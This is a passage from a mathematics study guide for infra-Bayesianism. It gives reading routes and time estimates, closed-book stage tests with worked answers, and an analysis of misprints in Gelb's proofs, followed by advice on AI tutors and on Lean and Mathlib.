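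The finite and compact routes take about 80 hours each, assuming two pages an hour, three hours for each stage's test, and 20 hours for the paper at the end. The Polish route adds about 150 hours, assuming the inframeasure posts take 40. At five hours a week, the finite or compact route would take 16 weeks, and the Polish route would take 46 in total. These figures are guesses and depend mostly on reading pace, so it makes sense to time the first ten pages and rescale.

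On the finite route, a reader can follow Aryal and colleagues' paper after the convex sets stage, and Kosoy and Pathak's after both stages. The compact route prepares a reader for the second and third parts of Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, including their proof sections. Part four, a natural next step, covers decision processes in which a credal set, rather than a single distribution, governs each transition, and gives an algorithm for finding an optimal policy over a finite number of steps. Part five introduces the theory's more general objects and applies them to puzzles about predictors, such as Newcomb's problem, so it prepares a reader for the Polish route.

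*Less Basic Inframeasure Theory* comes at the end of the Polish route, but a reader who wants only that post can read it straight after the duality stage and save about 50 hours. Kosoy's forecasting paper belongs after the selection stage even though its spaces are compact. It also requires Durrett's chapter on martingales.

### Convergence before transport

A reader might want to start with Villani's chapter 6, because a distance is more concrete than a topology. This would work for the lever machine, where measures converge in the Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance exactly when the probabilities of all prefixes converge. The reader could take that as the definition of convergence and prove compactness with the diagonal argument.

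The shortcut fails for continuous observations, where Villani's proof that convergence in the distance is equivalent to weak convergence uses Prokhorov's theorem. It is also misleading, because the factor γ in the metric affects the distance between two measures but not whether a sequence converges. A worst case exists because credal sets are compact in the weak topology, which doesn't depend on the choice of γ.

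### Kechris last

Kechris is difficult, but the better reason to leave it until last is that only two audited works, Kosoy's forecasting paper and thesis, use measurable selection. A reader could get through the rest, including the inframeasure posts, without learning that technique.

There is still a case for starting with Kechris. Every space of outcomes in the audited papers is Polish, and Kechris covers Polish spaces, their Borel sets, ΔX and measurable selection in 51 pages with one notation. Countable products of Polish spaces are Polish, as are open and closed subsets of Polish spaces and the spaces of measures on them, so a reader who learns this class first rarely needs any other. This order suits someone who has taken a good topology course and already knows that their agents will have continuous observations. But they will learn a selection theorem before they need one. Kechris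 also leaves Kolmogorov's theorem and regular conditional probabilities as exercises, and the recommended sections don't cover separation of convex sets, hemicontinuity or transport distances.

### Aliprantis and Border alone

The strongest argument for using only Aliprantis and Border is that a self-taught reader loses a lot of time to changes of convention. Authors define "hemicontinuous", "measurable correspondence" and even "total variation" differently. Using a single book avoids this, and Aliprantis and Border cover compactness of ΔX, duality, correspondences and measurable selection.

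Starting with Aliprantis and Border instead of Billingsley adds about 84 pages before Berge's theorem. With Billingsley first, compactness of ΔX takes 25 pages and the sets of measures stage takes another 42, for a total of 67. With Aliprantis and Border alone, compactness takes 125 pages, and the Hausdorff distance and hemicontinuity take 26 more, for a total of 151. At two pages an hour, the difference is 42 hours, more than half the compact route. Someone who plans to do the duality stage anyway will save most of those hours there, so starting with Aliprantis and Border is reasonable for them, though they will still need other sources for transport distances, the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem and Sion's theorem.

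### One test for each stage

Each test is written and closed-book, and lasts up to three hours. To pass, a reader needs a complete proof and an example that shows why the hypothesis matters. Someone who fails should reread the stage and wait at least two days before trying again, to forget the wording of the text. The test for the duality stage is the exercise sheet described after the answers.

- Convex sets: Prove that a linear function on the convex hull of finitely many points takes its minimum at one of those points. Decide whether "concave" or "convex" can replace "linear".
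- Bandits: A learner spends n of T rounds estimating the average outcome of an arm and then acts on the estimate. Derive a regret bound of order $n+T/\sqrt n$, ignoring logarithms, and find the best n. Show what can go wrong if the n outcomes are not independent.
- Convergence: Prove that Δ[0, 1] is compact. Then replace [0, 1] with the open interval (0, 1) and find the first line of the proof that fails.
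- Distance: Prove Gelb's Lemma 3 and its converse, and mark every use of compactness. Then show that the metrics with γ = 1/2 and γ = 0.9 give the same convergent sequences of measures on the history space, but that no constant C makes the second distance at most C times the first.
- Sets of measures: A correspondence F has a *closed graph* if $x_n\to x$, $u_n\to u$ and $u_n\in F(x_n)$ together imply $u\in F(x)$. Prove that a correspondence with nonempty values and a closed graph is upper hemicontinuous if its values lie in one compact metric space. Then drop compactness.
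- Histories: Nature draws x uniformly from [0, 1], and the lamp then lights with chance x at every step, independently. Find a regular conditional probability of x given the entire infinite sequence of readings.
- Conditioning: Prove that a single probability measure on a Polish space is tight. Then drop completeness.
- Selection: Prove the Kuratowski–Ryll-Nardzewski theorem. Then drop the requirement that the candidate sets be closed.

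### Answers

For an affine function on a convex set, the value at a mixture of points is the same mixture of their values, so it can't be below the lowest of them. For a concave function, the value at the mixture is at least that large, so the same bound holds. The bound can fail for convex functions. For example, $(x-\tfrac12)^2$ on [0, 1] equals $\tfrac14$ at both endpoints but 0 at their midpoint.

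The bandit bound is for the simpler version of Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm, where the best n is of order $T^{2/3}$. With a million rounds, n = 10,000 gives a bound of 20,000, while n = 1,000 gives about 32,600. If a single coin toss at the start fixes every outcome, the average is 0 or 1 however large n is, so the estimate never improves.

On (0, 1), the point masses at 1/n have no convergent subsequence, because the only possible limit is a point mass at 0, and 0 is not in the space. Billingsley's construction fails at the step that covers a set by finitely many open sets. In (0, 1), the closure of (0, 1/2) is (0, 1/2], and no finite number of the intervals (1/k, 1) covers it. Someone who uses the Riesz theorem instead should find the failure where the proof applies that theorem.

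For either value of γ, convergence in distance means all prefix probabilities converge. But two point masses on histories that first differ at step t are $0.5^t$ apart in one metric and $0.9^t$ apart in the other. The ratio of these distances is $1.8^t$, which has no upper bound.

For the closed-graph problem, suppose that points $u_n\in F(x_n)$ stay at least ε away from F(x) while $x_n\to x$. By compactness, some subsequence of the $u_n$ converges, and its limit lies in F(x) because the graph is closed, a contradiction. The result can fail without compactness. For example, let F(x) = {1/x} for x ≠ 0 and F(0) = {0}. The graph is closed in the plane, but the values grow without bound in absolute value as x approaches 0. Gelb's proof of Proposition 2 uses compactness in the same way to extract a limit from a sequence of worst measures.

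In the histories problem, the long-run fraction of lit steps equals x with probability 1, by the law of large numbers. The answer is the point mass at that fraction for sequences where it exists, and any fixed measure for the rest, a case many people forget. A full answer also needs a proof that the sequences with a long-run fraction form a Borel set, which is problem 3 of the entry self-test with a little more work.

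For the conditioning test, you can cover the space by countably many balls of radius 1/m, keep finitely many whose union has probability above $1-\varepsilon2^{-m}$, and intersect the closures of these unions over all m. The intersection is compact because the space is complete. The counterexample uses a subset N of [0, 1] such that neither N nor its complement contains a Borel set of positive length. For each Borel set B in [0, 1], the probability of B ∩ N is defined as the length of B. Every compact subset of N has probability 0, so the measure isn't tight.

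Every probability measure on the rational numbers is tight, because finitely many points carry almost all of its mass. But according to an abstract titled *On Prokhorov spaces*, David Preiss showed that the second half of Prokhorov's theorem fails there, so some family of measures on the rationals has compact closure without being tight. A reader is unlikely to find such a family in three hours.

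For selection, let E be a nonmeasurable subset of [0, 1]. Let F(t) be the set of rational numbers in [0, 1] if t is in E, and the set of irrational numbers in [0, 1] if t isn't in E. Both sets are dense, so every nonempty open subset of [0, 1] meets F(t) for every t, and F is therefore weakly measurable. But F has no measurable selection. If f were one, the set of t with f(t) rational would be measurable, and that set is E.

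### Infra-Exercises

*Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (Diffractor, Parker and Garrod, 2022) is a problem sheet that leads readers to the main duality theorem of the inframeasure posts. Diffractor (Alexander Appel) wrote it because people who want to prove new results need to practise proving things, and the original posts don't make them do that. Jack Parker, Connall Garrod and Thomas Larsen added definitions, proof sketches and commentary, and several other people tried the problems first.

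The sheet starts with functions on the real line. Readers show that an affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and that a continuous concave function is the minimum of the affine functions above it. They then find that if the concave function also never decreases, has Lipschitz constant 1 and is nonnegative at 0, all the affine functions above it have these three properties too. Later problems replace numbers with continuous functions and slopes with measures.

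A small case shows where the scale factors and offsets in the posts come from. Let

$$f(x)=\min(0.2+x,\;0.6).$$

This function has all the required properties. It is the lower of two lines, one with slope 1 and intercept 0.2, the other with slope 0 and intercept 0.6. Each slope is the scale factor on a measure, and each intercept is the offset. With a single outcome, a measure is a number, so the lines correspond to the pairs (1, 0.2) and (0, 0.6), and f(x) is the worse of their two values for each reward x.

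One reader's solutions, posted under *Infra-Exercises, Part 1*, show the risk of skipping problems that look repetitive. The reader proved the separation theorem in finite dimensions by taking the point of a closed convex set closest to a point outside it. When the sheet moved on to functionals, the reader did only part of problem 4, expecting to learn little beyond the earlier problems, and skipped problem 7 as a repetition. But in a space of functions there may be no closest point, so the proof has to use the Hahn–Banach theorem instead. For example, the entry self-test uses the functional $T(f)=f(0)-\int_0^1f(x)\,dx$. The functions with $T(f)=2$ form a closed convex set whose distance from the zero function is 1, but every function in the set is farther away than 1.

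The test for the duality stage is therefore to write a solution to every problem, including those that look repetitive, and to name the theorem used wherever a proof separates a point from a set in a function space. Another reader has posted full solutions on a blog, which are useful for checking answers. A commenter pointed out that people with no training in proofs might wrongly believe they had solved a problem, which is a good reason to swap solutions with someone.

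The sheet covers only the beginning of the theory, and the 2022 post described further sheets as upcoming. Two problems on the sheet share the number 5c, and its definition of a vector space lacked the condition a(bv) = (ab)v when a commenter checked it.

### Misprints as a test

Finding an error in a proof is better evidence of understanding than following a correct proof, and Gelb's proof sections contain some good errors to find. In Lemma 2 of the proof section on credal sets, Gelb states that the space of deterministic policies is *first-countable*, meaning that each policy has a countable list of neighbourhoods such that every neighbourhood of the policy contains one on the list. In the proof, Gelb writes the policy space as a product with one factor for each element of $(A\times O)^\omega$, the set of infinite histories. The index set should be $(A\times O)^*$, the set of finite histories.

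This looks like a typing slip rather than a display fault. Asterisks display correctly elsewhere on the same page, in symbols such as $m^*$ and $\pi^*$, and Gelb's main post uses the right set. Also, an infinite history has no next step, so there is no action for a policy to select.

The lemma is easy for finite histories. The lever machine has $4^n$ histories of length n, so there are countably many histories in all, and countably many finite sets of them. For each finite set, the policies that agree with π on it form a neighbourhood, and these neighbourhoods are the countable list.

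The lemma is false as printed. Let π be a point in a product with one factor {L, R} for each infinite history, and let $V_1,V_2,\dots$ be any countable list of neighbourhoods of π. Each $V_n$ contains every point that agrees with π on some finite set of histories. The union of these finite sets is countable, and there are uncountably many infinite histories, so some history h is in none of them. The points that agree with π at h form a neighbourhood of π, but no $V_n$ fits inside it, because every $V_n$ contains a point that disagrees with π at h.

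The slip matters because Gelb uses the lemma to prove continuity with sequences, and sequences aren't enough to prove continuity in the larger product. For example, the set of points that assign R to at most countably many infinite histories contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points. But its closure also contains the point that assigns R to every history, which is not in the set.

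Lemma 5 in the same proof section makes a different exercise, because its proof uses a theorem it doesn't need. Gelb uses the Heine–Cantor theorem to show that the loss g(π) is uniformly continuous over all policies. The proof only compares policies $\pi_n$ with their limit π, so continuity at π is enough.

Gelb's proof section on reinforcement learning makes a good final exam for the compact route. It contains at least four faults, and a pass is finding and repairing three:

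1. The definition of total loss leaves out the factor 1 − γ, so the stated bound of 1 is wrong. The correct bound is 1/(1 − γ). It is still finite, which is all that dominated convergence requires.
2. To bound the difference between two products of probabilities, Gelb shows that each factor under $\pi_n$ is at most ε more than under π. This handles only the case in which the product under $\pi_n$ is the larger one. The matching lower bound on each factor handles the other.
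3. The proof treats every randomised policy as a countable mixture of deterministic ones, the mistake that an integral over policies repairs.
4. The proof of Proposition 2 assumes that a regret has a limit when it may not.

The fourth fault is the hardest to see. Gelb sets out to show that if a family of policies fails to learn hypothesis j, it isn't optimal for the prior. Failing to learn means that the regret under j is at least some ε > 0 for values of γ arbitrarily close to 1. Gelb takes limits inside the sum over hypotheses, but this regret may have no limit. For example, it could be ε when the whole-number part of 1/(1 − γ) is even and 0 when it is odd. A shorter argument repairs the proof. Regrets are never negative, so whenever the regret under j is at least ε, the average regret is at least ε times the prior weight of j. The family that does learn has a smaller average regret than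 this for all γ close enough to 1. The proof of Proposition 3 in the credal set section has the same fault and can be repaired the same way.

### AI tutors

Current AI models can prove any theorem in these stages, but a reader will probably learn more by using them for explanations and practice problems than for finished proofs, which leave the reader nothing to work out.

The stage tests should be done without an AI tutor, because success with one open is poor evidence that a stage is finished. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which high school students in Turkey had access to a chatbot during mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chat interface did much better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam where nobody could use it. A version that gave hints designed by teachers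 largely avoided this harm.

A tutor is most useful after the reader has written a proof. The reader can ask the tutor to point out the first unjustified step without fixing it. The reader can also ask for five variants of a theorem, each with one hypothesis changed, and decide which are true before seeing the answers.

The main danger is that a tutor's fluent explanation hides a gap the reader should have noticed. Given Gelb's Lemma 2, a tutor may read ω as an asterisk without saying so and explain the correct lemma, so the reader never learns that the printed one is false. The phrase "by compactness" can also hide a gap. In Gelb's existence proof, it could refer to the compactness of the history space, the space of policies, ΔX or a single credal set. A reader should write down which one applies at each step before comparing lists with the tutor.

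### Lean and Mathlib

Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and Mathlib is its main library of mathematics. Mathlib now covers much of the convergence stage, including Tychonoff's theorem for arbitrary products, the portmanteau theorem, tight sets of measures and the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, another way to quantify how far apart two measures are. It also has the Riesz, Hahn–Banach, Alaoglu and Arzelà–Ascoli theorems.

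Prokhorov's theorem is a recent addition to Mathlib. Gouëzel (2025), in *Prokhorov theorem #32701*, proposed a version for compact sets $K_n$ and numbers $u_n$ that tend to 0. It states that the probability measures giving at most $u_n$ to the complement of $K_n$, for every n, form a compact set. Every tight set lies inside a set of this kind. Gouëzel's proof doesn't require a metric. Mathlib's proof that the space of probability measures on a compact space is compact uses the Riesz theorem, so a reader who took Billingsley's route will find a different proof there.

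The converse, that sets with compact closure are tight, is also available. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) uses it in Lean to prove that if random variables $Z_n$ converge in distribution, then for every η > 0 there is a K such that P(|$Z_n$| > K) ≤ η for all n.

For the histories stage, *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* describes how Mathlib uses the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem to build product measures for any family of probability measures, even an uncountable one. *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean* (2025) cites a Mathlib version of Doob's martingale convergence theorems, and Kosoy's forecasting paper uses tools of this kind. Mathlib changes quickly, so a reader should search the current version for a selection theorem, Sion's theorem or Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality before relying on any of them.

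Lean is very good at catching a missing hypothesis. For example, Mathlib's theorem that a product of first-countable spaces is first-countable requires countably many factors. In Gelb's Lemma 2, Lean can infer this countability if histories are finite, but if they are infinite it can't, and the proof doesn't compile. Formalising can also expose unnecessary hypotheses. The Brownian motion project credits Gouëzel with suggestions that let it weaken a theorem's assumption from a metric to a pseudometric, in which different points can be at distance 0.

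But Lean only checks that a proof establishes the statement someone typed, which may not be the one they meant. Mathlib defines its standard integral to be 0 when a function has no finite integral, so you can prove in Lean that this integral is less than 1 for the earlier counter, whose expected reading is infinite. A theorem with contradictory hypotheses also compiles. So does a file with "sorry" in place of a proof, though Lean prints a warning.

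A checked proof also doesn't show that the reader understands it. On Lean's public leaderboard for hard formalisation problems, the top AI system, Axiom Prover, has solved 264. A reader can give a lemma to such a system and get back a correct proof without learning anything. If they write the Lean proof by hand instead, much of the effort goes into details such as converting between (A × B) × C and A × (B × C), which Lean treats as different types. For most newcomers, the best compromise is to write only the statement in Lean, with every hypothesis explicit, and do the proof on paper.

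### How the study usually fails

| What goes wrong | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The prerequisites never end | A month passes without a page of an agent paper | Read Gelb's next part and note what is missing |
| Reading replaces proving | Every line looks right, but the reader can't start the proof on a blank page | Take the stage test before reading on |
| The theory gets too general | The notes fill up with nets or Souslin sets that the target paper never uses | Restate the theorem for a compact metric space |
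| Topologies blur together | "Converges" appears without a topology, or the reader expects the probability of every event to converge | Work through the lamp that eventually stays dark |
| A familiar-looking step gets skipped | "As before" stands where a proof moves from finite dimensions to functions | Write that step out in full |
| The text is wrong | One line takes more than an hour | Test the line on the lever machine with two steps |
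| A tutor did the thinking | The reader can't say which space is compact | Redo the proof the next day without the tutor |

A reader who fails the same test twice has usually missed something in an earlier stage. Someone who twice fails to prove Gelb's Lemma 3, for example, should go back to the portmanteau theorem before rereading Villani. A reader who passes the earlier test can then try a different text for the stage they failed: Figalli and Glaudo for distances, or Delatte and Wilkins for Berge's theorem.
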